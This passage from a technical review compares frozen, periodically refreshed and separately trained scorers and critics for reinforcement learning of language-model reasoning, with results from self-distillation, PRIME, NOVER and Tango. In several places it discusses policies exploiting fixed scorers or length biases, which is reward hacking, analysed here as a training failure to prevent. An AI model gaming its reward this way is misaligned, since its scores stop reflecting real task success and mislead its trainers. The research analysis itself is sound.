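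TAMTRL multiplies the teacher's score by the outcome reward, so a wrong final answer gets no reward however highly the teacher rates the memories. Adding the two rewards instead lowered the average over seven tests from 39.3% to 19.2% for a policy with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 43.2% to 38.0% for one with 1.7 billion. Two baselines used fixed scorers. Training with a language model that graded each memory gave averages of 36.7% for the smaller policy and 39.5% for the larger, slightly below training on outcomes alone (37.3% and 40.2%). Training with a trained reward model gave 37.2% and 41.2%. These scorers also differ from TAMTRL's teacher in what they see and measure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, which would require a frozen copy of the same teacher.

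In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) use a frozen model to measure how well another model asks questions. BALAR is a procedure for choosing clarifying questions, such as those a doctor might ask a patient. It keeps a probability for each possible situation and picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. The procedure needs no training, but it can be used to train a smaller model, the student, to ask questions directly. In the reinforcement-learning version, the student earns a reward when a reply makes the final answer less uncertain. Uncertainty can also fall because a wrong answer has become more likely, so the choice of test matters. Echarghaoui and colleagues had a frozen Qwen model give the final answers, which means that improvements must come from the questions. Over 18 repetitions on a medical benchmark, the frozen model's accuracy was 12.1% higher in relative terms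 with the student's questions than with those of the untrained model. The relative gain was 8.1% when the student was instead trained to imitate BALAR's questions.

In RLSF, the self-feedback method of van Niekerk and colleagues, the frozen model rates only its own responses, so the policy cannot search for text that the frozen model overrates. However, the two reward models trained on those ratings do score new text. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, where a scorer must pick the better of two responses, they were right 76.1% and 81.4% of the time, compared with 97.0% for URM. RLSF improved accuracy on GSM8K, but its reward models still make many errors that a policy could exploit.

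### Limiting what the policy can gain from an error

A cap on the reward can make a frozen scorer harder to exploit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic to predict whether an attempt will succeed, froze it and used it as the only reward. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower (a correlation of −0.43). When the raw score was the reward, the policy stopped reasoning.

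Correcting for length was not enough. With the corrected score as a continuous reward, accuracy rose above that of PPO with real outcome rewards and then fell back. What worked was to turn the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v-b(\ell)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's score, $b(\ell)$ the correction for a response of length $\ell$, and $\tau$ the threshold, 0.5215. Li, Li and colleagues set the correction and threshold once, on 512 attempts, where the rule agreed with the checking program 93.4% of the time. Raising a score further above the threshold does not increase the reward, so the policy gains nothing by continuing to exploit the remaining length bias. Three runs of more than 300 steps with this reward matched PPO.

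The cap works better for finished attempts than for partial reasoning. If a trainer applied the same threshold to every prefix, only a step that crossed it would earn a reward, and a step that raised the potential from 0.1 to 0.5 would earn nothing.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a frozen judge that stayed accurate as the policy changed. The experimenters calibrated it once, on answers from four other models, and then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded the true correctness of all 25,600 samples in each run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's real accuracy, and responses grew longer without receiving higher rewards. But the runs were short. Li, Li and colleagues' policy produces 25,600 attempts in 25 steps, and the policy that exploited Intuitor's fixed scorer did so after about 22,400 responses. Zhao and colleagues expect larger-scale training on self-certainty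 to need periodic updates to the scorer or a schedule that mixes fixed and live scoring.

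## Scorers refreshed from the policy during training

A refreshed scorer is a compromise between a live one and a frozen one. Most experiments that compare refresh schedules come from self-distillation, where the policy imitates a copy of itself that has extra information. In two of them, training failed when the copy was almost identical to the policy, but the two had conflicting results on whether refreshing the copy works better than freezing it.

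### Refresh rules and lag

Let $\theta_t$ be the policy's parameters after training step $t$ and $\phi_t$ the scorer's. The two usual refresh rules are periodic copying every $M$ steps,

$$\phi_t=\begin{cases}\theta_t & \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } M\\ \phi_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and a moving average with rate $\alpha$:

$$\phi_t=(1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1}+\alpha\,\theta_t$$

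Under a third rule, conditional copying, the trainer copies the policy only when a measurement such as the average reward meets some condition.

The lag is the number of training steps by which the scorer trails the policy. With periodic copying it runs from 0 to $M-1$ and starts again, so it averages $(M-1)/2$. A moving average mixes all past versions of the policy, and the version from $k$ steps ago has a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. Its average lag is

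$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Copying with $M=50$ therefore lags the policy by 24.5 steps on average, and a moving average with $\alpha=0.04$ lags it by 24. Comparing these two schedules shows whether anything besides the scorer's average age matters. Their spread of ages differs, because a copied scorer is never more than 49 steps old, while 13% of the moving average's weight falls on versions at least 50 steps old. The starting model also keeps a large share of the moving average early in a run. With $\alpha=0.01$, it still has 40% of the weight after 90 steps.

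Periodic copying comes from Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a network to predict future reward. The training target for a state is the immediate reward plus the network's own prediction for the next state, so every update to the network also changes the target. Mnih and colleagues (2015) computed the target with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which they replaced only at intervals.

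Lag slows the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. If the policy stopped changing, a refreshed scorer would become identical to a live one, so training with either can settle on the same policies. In Q-learning, real rewards correct the remaining errors over time, but progress scores have no such safeguard. *I-SDPO* (2026) argues similarly that in self-distillation, a moving average delays and smooths the process but can't add independent knowledge or correct an error shared by both models.

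A scorer copied periodically from the policy has the advantages of a frozen scorer between copies. Stored scores also stay valid through several updates on the same batch, unless a refresh occurs partway through.

### Why self-distillation is close evidence

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the policy but has extra information in its prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The policy first writes an attempt. The trainer then adds feedback $f$ to the prompt, such as an error message or a correct attempt from the same group, and computes how probable each token of the original attempt is for the informed model. The advantage of token $a$ after text $s$ is

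$$A(a)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,f)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

Now suppose the extra information is the reference answer $y^*$. By Bayes' rule, which also underlies PACR's proposition, a reasoning step $h$ after prefix $s$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(h\mid s,y^*)}{\pi(h\mid s)}=\log\frac{\pi(y^*\mid s,h)}{\pi(y^*\mid s)}$$

The left side is the self-distillation advantage summed over the step's tokens, and the right side is PACR's progress gain. If the policy writes a step with probability 0.2, or 0.5 when given the answer, both sides equal $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$. The step then multiplies the answer's probability by 2.5, for example from 0.3 to 0.75. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proves the same identity for single tokens. Its example is the equation $2x+3=7$, where writing "2x = 4" raises the probability of the correct answer and writing "5x = 7" lowers it.

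The identity requires the four probabilities to come from one consistent joint distribution, and a language model's probabilities may not. If the model had given the answer a probability of 0.6 before the step, the identity would require a probability of 1.5 after it, which is impossible. The two sides of the identity come from different prompts, one that shows the answer and asks for reasoning and one that shows the reasoning and asks for the answer, so the model's probabilities need not be consistent across them.

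The mismatch may also be systematic. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, a teacher that is given the answer stops expressing doubt. It would assign a low probability to a phrase like "wait, let me check", so the phrase would get a strongly negative advantage even if it hardly changes the probability of the answer. The review cites an experiment in which giving the teacher extra information lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms.

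The type of extra information also matters. If $f$ is an error message, applying Bayes' rule literally would reward tokens that make the error more likely. SDPO avoids this by prompting the informed model to solve the question correctly. *AgentOPSD* (2026), which applies self-distillation to agents, explicitly states the necessary assumption that the informed model behaves like the policy does in its successful attempts. Under that assumption, the log-ratio equals the gain in the logarithm of the chance of eventual success, which is closer to the ideal potential than PACR's score is.

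With an older copy $\phi$ as the teacher, the advantage has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(h\mid s,y^*)}{\pi_\theta(h\mid s)}=\log\frac{\pi_\phi(h\mid s,y^*)}{\pi_\phi(h\mid s)}+\log\frac{\pi_\phi(h\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(h\mid s)}$$

The first term is the progress gain according to the older copy. The second term pulls the policy back towards that copy, as a KL penalty would. In the example, suppose the current policy has learned to write the step with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. The advantage is now $\ln(0.5/0.4)=0.223$, which is a gain of 0.916 minus a penalty of 0.693. Refreshing the teacher changes both the scorer and the copy that the penalty pulls the policy towards. Refreshing the scorer in PACR would change only the scorer, so a schedule that stabilises self-distillation might help less with a progress reward.

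*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) also connects the two fields. It sums the log-ratios over an attempt, which gives the final log-probability of the extra information minus the initial one. It then concludes from the shaping theorem that this reward leaves the best policies unchanged. But the theorem requires a final potential of zero, which this reward doesn't have.

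### A sweep of refresh schedules

The most detailed comparison is *When Should the Teacher Move?*, in which Guo, Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions. The teacher received a correct response from the same group if there was one, and otherwise any available feedback. The policy learned to match the teacher's next-token distribution. The outcome reward determined which responses the teacher received but wasn't part of the loss. Each run lasted 100 training steps, and the test used 16 responses to each of 210 held-out questions.

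| Schedule | Average lag (steps) | Test accuracy | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every step ($M=1$) | 0 | Stopped at step 16 | about 1.05 |
| $M=2$ | 0.5 | 22.5% | 0.90 |
| $M=3$ | 1 | 67.3% | 1.72 |
| $M=4$ | 1.5 | 65.6% | 1.54 |
| $M=5$ | 2 | 65.3% | 2.00 |
| $M=8$ | 3.5 | 59.6% | 1.41 |
| $M=10$ | 4.5 | 66.9% | 0.55 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.1$ | 9 | 64.5% | 1.42 |
| $M=20$ | 9.5 | 62.9% | 0.60 |
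| Moving average, $\alpha=0.04$ | 24 | 71.3% | 0.73 |
| $M=50$ | 24.5 | 75.5% | 0.50 |
| Frozen | Grows throughout | 69.7% | 0.44 |

The two shortest intervals failed. With $M=1$, sequence lengths passed 8,000 tokens by step 10. With $M=2$, the average response length jumped from about 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 one step later. Guo and colleagues explain that a teacher this close to the policy can no longer correct its drift. This fits the decomposition above, since the pull towards an earlier version almost disappears when the lag is close to zero.

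They also argue that longer intervals work because of isolation, meaning periods in which the teacher doesn't change at all. Their evidence is the pair with matched lags, where copying every 50 steps beat the moving average by 4.2 points and kept entropy lower. But in another nearly matched pair from the sweep, $M=20$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the moving average scored 1.6 points higher. Copying had the lower entropy in both pairs, so the case for isolation is stronger for entropy than for accuracy.

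Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the refresh interval $M$. $M=3$ did better than $M=8$ and $M=20$, and every interval from 3 to 20 did worse than never refreshing. The best schedule in the sweep, $M=50$, amounted to a frozen teacher replaced once, halfway through training. The trainer copies the policy at steps 50 and 100 of a 100-step run, and the second copy comes too late to affect training.

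The sweep used one seed per setting. With 210 test questions, the choice of questions alone gives each accuracy a standard error of up to about 3 points. That error is far too small to explain the failures at $M=1$ and $M=2$, but the order of the middle rows could easily change.

### Longer runs and gated copying

Guo and colleagues then extended training to 300 steps. When the policy was copied into the teacher every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at 74.4% at step 187, fell to zero at step 189 and never recovered. The policy wrote repetitive text, and later refreshes copied the damaged policy into the teacher.

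To prevent this, they propose copying the policy only when it passes three gates:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
2. The average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its value at the last copy.
3. The longest response in those five steps is no more than 3.2 times the average length.

They removed each gate in turn and also tested two frozen teachers: the starting model and the $M=50$ run's teacher at step 100.

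| Schedule, 300 steps | Number of copies | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every 50 steps | 6 | 74.4% | 0% |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.04$ | Continuous | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| Frozen starting model | 0 | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| Frozen from step 100 | None after step 100 | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Gated copying | 3 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| Without the 30-step gate | 12 | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Without the reward gate | 6 | 78.1% | 0% |
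| Without the length gate | 4 | 79.2% | 77.1% |

Gating mainly helps by keeping accuracy high. The moving average reached almost the same peak and then lost 8.5 points, so a trainer who saved the best checkpoint would have lost only about one point by using the moving average instead of gating. By the end, the run scored by the starting model had also overtaken both runs whose scorers were refreshed unconditionally.

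The reward gate limits how many times the teacher can be refreshed, because each new copy requires a reward more than 0.05 above the reward at the previous copy, and the reward can't exceed 1. In the chemistry run, the teacher was refreshed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third copy was 0.844, so a fourth required more than 0.894, which the policy never reached. The teacher then stayed frozen for the last 170 steps while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. This result supports freezing a well-chosen later copy at least as much as it supports continued refreshing.

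Guo and colleagues blame the collapse on the copy at step 150, when the policy's entropy was unusually high. The control that froze the teacher at step 100 didn't collapse. This partly supports their explanation, but the control also left out the later copies. However, the original run reached its best accuracy 37 steps after the copy at step 150. A run that skipped only that copy would test the explanation directly.

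The collapse is well replicated. With three seeds each on chemistry and biology, copying every 50 steps fell to zero in all six runs, between steps 189 and 230 on chemistry and between steps 120 and 170 on biology. Neither the moving average nor gated copying collapsed in any run. On chemistry, gated copying finished at 80.5% on average, compared with 71.1% for the moving average. On biology, gated copying finished about one point higher (48.2% compared with 47.1%), but the test had only 50 questions. The ablations and frozen controls were each run once.

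Training with copying every 50 steps did not collapse on physics questions or on a tool-use task, where each schedule had one run. Gated copying had the best final accuracy on both, but it didn't always keep its gains. Its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.6% on tool use, and from 57.3% to 48.5% in the first seed on biology. Guo and colleagues chose the gate thresholds on the short chemistry sweep and kept them for every task, which makes the comparison fairer. Nine gate settings tested on biology all finished between 46.3% and 48.5% without a collapse.

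### Other comparisons of refreshed and frozen teachers

In SDPO, the refreshed model also supplies a distillation target. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and recorded the best accuracy up to step 90, averaged over three seeds. Training with a live teacher reached 36.1% and eventually diverged. A frozen teacher gave 48.8%, a moving-average teacher with $\alpha=0.01$ gave 49.3%, and a "trust-region" teacher, which interpolates between the current and starting teachers, gave 50.6%.

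The moving average's half-point lead over the frozen teacher is smaller than the frozen teacher's standard error of 0.7. Average accuracy up to step 90 separates them more clearly, but the difference is still small (45.3% against 44.4%, each with a standard error of 0.2). The two teachers also had much in common, since the starting model still had 40% of the moving average's weight at step 90. The frozen teacher's parameters stayed the same, but its inputs changed as the trainer gave it new feedback and new correct attempts from the improving policy.

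*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Updating the teacher as a moving average with a rate of 0.05 shortened responses and lowered performance more than freezing it did. The paper suggests a feedback loop, in which training makes the policy more confident and the refreshed teacher then trains it to be even more confident.

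By contrast, *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that every refresh strategy clearly beat a frozen teacher on Qwen3-8B. Moving averages also did better than periodic copies, which reverses the order Guo and colleagues found at 100 steps. One of the strategies synchronised the teacher at every step, the rule that failed in both SDPO and the schedule sweep. If the claim about every strategy includes this one, a lag of zero isn't always harmful.

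| Experiment | Live teacher | Periodic copies | Moving average | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Should the Teacher Move?*, 100 steps | Failed | 75.5% | 71.3% | 69.7% |
| The same, final accuracy at 300 steps | Not run | 0% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | 36.1% | Not listed | 49.3% | 48.8% |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* | Compared with frozen | Up to 63.47% | Up to 65.35% | Worse than refreshed |
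| *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* | Not listed | Not listed | Worse than frozen | Best |

*VISD* (2026), which presents a video-reasoning method, compared a live teacher, a teacher copied from the policy every 10 steps and a moving-average teacher. Training with the moving average ended with the highest reward, and the copied teacher caused larger gradients and a sharper disturbance late in training. A teacher copied every 10 steps lags the policy by only 4.5 steps on average, so this result is weak evidence about longer intervals.

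The experiments differ in model, task and the information given to the teacher, so they don't show why their results disagree. Perhaps refreshing helps when the policy's recent changes are mostly improvements and hurts when they are mostly a loss of caution, because a refresh passes both on to the teacher.

### Copying once the policy has caught up

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, uses a different condition for copying. (This is not the Zhang who surveyed credit assignment.) The method, ELGO, is for looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times, here four. Its teacher exaggerates the difference between the first and last pass:

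$$\log\pi_T=1.5\,\log P^{(4)}-0.5\,\log P^{(1)}+\text{constant}$$

The teacher supplies a distillation target alongside the outcome reward. The target comes from a stored copy of the model. Every five steps, the trainer checks the estimated KL divergence per token between the policy and this copy, averaged over those five steps. If it is below 0.02, the current policy replaces the stored copy.

Zhang argues against both live and permanently frozen teachers. If the teacher moved each time the policy reached it, and the first pass stayed the same, the exaggerated difference would grow by half in every round, reaching 7.6 times its original size after five rounds. A teacher that never moves eventually only holds the policy near its starting point.

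A simplified calculation shows how refreshing loosens that hold. If we ignore the exaggeration and assume the policy reaches its optimum before each copy, $m$ refreshes have the same effect as dividing the penalty weight $\beta$ by $m+1$. For a question that the starting model solves 20% of the time and $\beta=1$, the optimal success rate is 40% before any refresh, 65% after one and 83% after two. But the experiments used $\beta=0.01$, where the optimum is already close to 100% without a refresh, so the calculation gives little reason to expect refreshing to raise accuracy.

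On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, ELGO averaged 64.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for GRPO. Zhang ran one seed for 100 steps and didn't compare the copying rule with others, so the experiment doesn't show whether the timing of the refreshes caused the 1.9-point gain.

### Does self-distillation beat outcome rewards?

*More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten self-distillation methods against GRPO on four agent benchmarks, each with models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Five methods use the teacher for an additional training loss, three use it to adjust the advantages, one also uses it to shape rewards, and one adds teacher-written continuations that the environment has verified.

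Only PCSD (54.3%) and AgentOPSD (51.3%) beat GRPO's average of 49.7% over the twelve combinations, and neither won on all twelve. Each result comes from one 100-step training run, and the study's eight seeds repeat only the test. Single runs can be very misleading here. On the ScienceWorld benchmark, eight of the eleven trained 2-billion-parameter models ended with exactly the same very low score.

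An improvement over GRPO need not come from the teacher. GRPO+OPSD performed best on WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark, at every model size. But Zhong and colleagues note that the gradient of its additional loss, as implemented, doesn't depend on the teacher's scores, so the gain didn't come from the teacher's judgement of individual tokens.

### Co-rewarding: a slow copy that supplies labels

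Refreshed copies can also provide answers for the policy to match. In one version of *Co-rewarding* (2025), the labels are majority answers from a slowly updated copy of the policy rather than the policy itself. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) explains that the copy follows a moving average of the policy, so the policy affects its own labels only after a delay.

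Three other self-rewarding methods collapsed on both training sets, while the version with the slow copy trained stably. The copy's labels became steadily more accurate as it was updated. Without updates, their accuracy hardly changed during training and the final results were clearly worse.

The votes that Shafayat and colleagues took once from the starting model also kept training stable, but any errors in those votes remained throughout training. Updating the scorer slowly can correct some of these errors, but it can also spread a wrong majority answer. PACR and MIG already use the known correct answer, so refreshing the scorer can't improve their labels and can only improve the estimate of how much each reasoning step helps.

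### NOVER: a refreshed scorer that supplies the reward

*NOVER* (2025) provides the most direct evidence, because its refreshed copy scores reasoning by the probability of a reference answer. The method is for tasks without a checking program, such as open-ended questions and translation. A copy of the policy, called the proxy, reads the finished reasoning $t$ and assigns a probability to each token of the reference answer $g$. The score is a modified perplexity, for which lower is better:

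$$P=\exp\left(\frac{-\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_i\log\pi_\phi(g_i\mid q,t,g_{<i})}{\max(1,\,1+\log|t|)}\right)$$

The trainer ranks the attempts in each group by this score. Depending on the task, either only the best attempt earns a reward or every attempt earns one based on its rank. Because only the order counts, a refresh that makes the proxy more confident without reordering the attempts doesn't change the rewards, though it can change progress rewards based on the size of a gain. NOVER scores each attempt as a whole, so it doesn't assign credit to separate steps.

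Every 100 steps, NOVER sets the proxy's parameters to a weighted average of their current values (90%) and the policy's (10%). The proxy therefore follows the policy very slowly. After 1,000 steps the starting model still has 35% of the weight, and in a long run the proxy would lag the policy by about 950 steps on average, almost forty times the lag from copying the policy every 50 steps. The proxy needs little extra memory because NOVER trains only small adapters, about 0.4% of the parameters, and the policy and the proxy share the rest.

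With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% over seven tasks, compared with 38.9% after supervised training on the same examples and 31.1% before training. These results are averaged over three runs and don't isolate the effect of refreshing the scorer.

In an ablation that tracked response length, some runs trained with only the format and perplexity rewards produced long, garbled text, and in others the reasoning shrank to little more than a keyword. Synchronising the proxy with the policy helped considerably, but the length of responses still occasionally grew out of control. Training became stable with the full method, which also rewards attempts that are both shorter and better than others in the group and gives no reward to badly formatted ones. In one test, it remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

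The paper attributes the failures to a mismatch between the proxy and the changing policy, but the formula may also contribute to the runaway length. Its denominator grows with the length of the reasoning, which lowers the perplexity. If the reference answer has an average log-probability of −2 per token, the perplexity is 1.43 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.29 after 1,000. The longer attempt ranks higher even though the answer is no more probable. This would happen with a live, frozen or refreshed scorer.

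## Separately trained critics

A separate critic has its own parameters and training signal. It can learn to predict whether the policy will succeed if it keeps reasoning, whereas a forced answer only shows what the policy could answer now. But most critics learn from the policy's attempts, so they still depend on it. In one careful test, value networks were barely better than chance at picking the best next step.

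### What the critics learn to predict

PPO's value network reads a prefix and estimates the reward still to come. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, train it to minimise a squared error, averaged over the policy's attempts. For a single attempt, the error is

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t}\big(G_t-V_\phi(s_t)\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the attempt, $s_t$ is the prefix at token $t$, and $G_t$ is the reward from that point on, which equals the outcome $R$ if there are no other rewards. Predicting the average outcome minimises squared error, so if the policy would succeed in eight of ten continuations of a prefix, the network should output 0.8. But a long prefix rarely occurs twice, so the network usually gets a single label for it, 0 or 1, and has to estimate the 0.8 from similar prefixes in other attempts.

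A process reward model usually learns from labels for individual steps. If $c_k$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the model's score for the step is $s_k$, training minimises

$$-\big[c_k\log s_k+(1-c_k)\log(1-s_k)\big]$$

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of labels. Human raters can judge each step, or a model can finish each prefix several times, and the share of correct results becomes the label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds substitutes that take less work, such as FreePRM, which derives step labels from the correctness of the final answer. These labels have different meanings. A line that restates the question is correct but doesn't improve the chance of success, and a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach.

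An implicit process reward model needs labels only for complete attempts. PRIME, the method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, uses a second language model $\pi_\phi$ as the critic and compares its token probabilities with those of a reference model:

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

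The token rewards add up to a score $r_\phi(y)$ for the attempt, which the trainer fits to the outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\big[R\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))+(1-R)\log(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y)))\big]$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. According to *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), a critic of this kind beat one trained on automatically generated step labels while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels did not improve it further.

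Cui and colleagues give the optimal score for an attempt as $R$ plus a constant that depends only on the question. In this ideal case, a step that raises the reference model's chance of eventual success from $p$ to $p'$ earns about $\beta\ln(p'/p)$ in token rewards. With PRIME's $\beta$ of 0.05, going from 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.035. This is a logarithmic gain like PACR's, but for eventual success instead of an immediate answer.

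| Scorer | Training label | What its score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Value network | Outcome of the policy's attempts | The policy's chance of success if it continues |
| Process reward model with step labels | Human judgement or counted continuations | Whether the step is correct, or the chance of success after it |
| Implicit process reward model | Outcome of complete attempts | Ideally, the logarithmic gain in the reference model's chance of success |
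| Forced-answer confidence | None | The chance that an answer given now would be correct |

Halfway through a long derivation that the policy usually completes, an accurate value network would give a high score, while a forced-answer scorer would give a low one.

### Why the critic has to keep up

When the critic has its own parameters, a policy update affects its scores only through the next batch of training data, which contains different attempts with different outcomes. The critic's estimates therefore lag behind the policy. Convergence proofs for actor–critic methods, which train a policy and a value estimate together, usually require the critic to learn faster than the policy, so that the policy changes little while the critic catches up.

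Suppose the policy's chance of success on some kind of prefix rises by 0.002 per training step, and each critic update closes 5% of the gap between the critic's estimate and the true value. If the critic updates every step, the gap settles at 0.002/0.05 = 0.04. If it updates only every third step, the true value rises by 0.006 between updates and the gap settles at 0.006/0.05 = 0.12.

A uniform gap would do little harm because it cancels when one potential is subtracted from another, but policies don't improve uniformly. If a new technique appears in 1% of attempts, a PRIME batch of 256 questions with four attempts each contains about ten examples of it. The critic's scores for this text will mostly reflect what it learned from older text, so its errors are likely to be largest on reasoning the policy has just started to write.

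Overestimates are also easier to correct than underestimates. If the critic overrates the technique, the policy uses it more often, and the outcomes show that the score was too high. The policy may use an underrated technique less often, which leaves the critic even fewer examples to learn from. The outcome reward can still reinforce the technique, provided the progress reward doesn't outweigh it.

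PRIME follows the usual rule, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the critic and half that for the policy. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a further safeguard for training from expert demonstrations. In each round, its reward model learns to distinguish the demonstrations from attempts by all past policies. This should stop it from forgetting faults that the latest policy no longer shows.

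### How well value networks rank steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's value network for a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH problems. They estimated the true value of each prefix by letting the policy finish it 256 times, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. The share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of this value started low and reached only 65%. Errors grew towards the end of the reasoning. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps on early steps, which resemble the training data, but less on later ones, which are more varied.

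They then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

The network's explained variance, a standard measure of how well a value network predicts returns, was between 0.7 and 0.9, so it wasn't simply undertrained. A network can score well by recognising which questions are hard, even if it can't rank alternative next steps. For example, if true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions and 0.05 between alternative next steps, a network that predicts only each question's average explains 97% of the variance in those values.

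VinePPO replaces the value network with continuations sampled from the current policy, nine per prefix by default. A step's advantage is the average reward of continuations that start after the step minus the average reward of those that start before it. The method reliably identified the best of five steps, and 70% to 90% of its value estimates fell within 0.05 of the truth. But with nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from prefixes where success or failure is nearly certain.

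PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, and VinePPO reached higher test accuracy, so poor value estimates lowered PPO's accuracy. This result may not apply to the best current critics. Ai and colleagues mention two 2025 papers, by Yuan and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, that revisit PPO to improve value modelling. The frozen critic in *Unlocking the Critic* was accurate after its length correction, but it judged complete attempts, which is easier than ranking next steps.

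### PRIME: an updated critic against a fixed one

PRIME starts the critic as a copy of the policy and updates it on every batch. Cui and colleagues added its token rewards to four algorithms, including RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, and REINFORCE, which subtracts nothing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 240 steps. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks.

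| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

With RLOO, PRIME also needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward.

To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues first trained a critic on 500,000 additional solutions by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They kept it fixed in one run and kept updating it on the policy's attempts in another. The fixed critic was good at telling correct attempts from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy declined throughout the run. Updated critics became more accurate, and the policy trained with the updated version did better. Cui and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

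The best critic started as a plain copy of the policy, with no additional training. At first it was identical to the reference model, so all its rewards were zero, and it learned only from the policy's attempts. This suggests that the match between the critic's training data and the policy's text matters more than the amount of data. Keeping the critic fully up to date mattered less. When Cui and colleagues updated it just before it scored each batch instead of afterwards, its accuracy increased but the training reward hardly changed.

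The way PRIME uses its scores helps explain why a fixed critic does harm. If there is no discount, the token rewards from token $t$ onward add up to

$$r_\phi(y)-\sum_{i<t}r_\phi(y_i)$$

The subtracted sum depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline. Apart from PRIME's adjustment for the other attempts in the group, the average update is therefore the same as if the critic's score for the complete attempt were an additional outcome reward. The token scores can reduce noise in the update, but they don't change its average direction. Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged, but that requires a final potential of zero, and PRIME's is $r_\phi(y)$. An accurate critic mostly repeats the outcome reward, while one that has become inaccurate can favour wrong attempts.

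This also fits their comparison of two uses for the critic. Using it as a source of rewards gave 39.4%, while using it as PPO's value network, where it could only change the baseline, gave 36.6%, close to PPO's 35.8%.

### Training a generator and a verifier together

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a critic that writes out its judgement. The policy, here called the generator, produces a solution in steps. A second language model, the verifier, labels each step correct or incorrect and then judges the whole solution. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step earns $1/K$ if the verifier labels it correct and $-1/K$ if it labels it incorrect. The verifier also learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for agreeing with the checking program about the final answer and for following the format, but receives no labels for individual steps.

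This arrangement nearly failed early in training because the generator was usually wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect. If the generator solves 10% of its questions, this verdict is right 90% of the time but provides no useful feedback. Tango therefore weights correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. With 10 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

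After a 40-step warm-up, Tango also updates its verifier only once for every three generator updates, because the generator learns more slowly. This reverses the usual order, but it doesn't refute the rule that critics should adapt faster, because the number of updates is a poor measure of learning speed.

After 200 generator steps each, GRPO with Tango averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks and GRPO alone averaged 37.0%. On four tests outside mathematics, the averages were 61.1% with Tango and 57.6% without it. The gains on AIME 2024 and 2025 amount to only two and three problems, but accuracy also rose by about seven points on the larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench sets. The comparison does not count the compute used to train Tango's second model.

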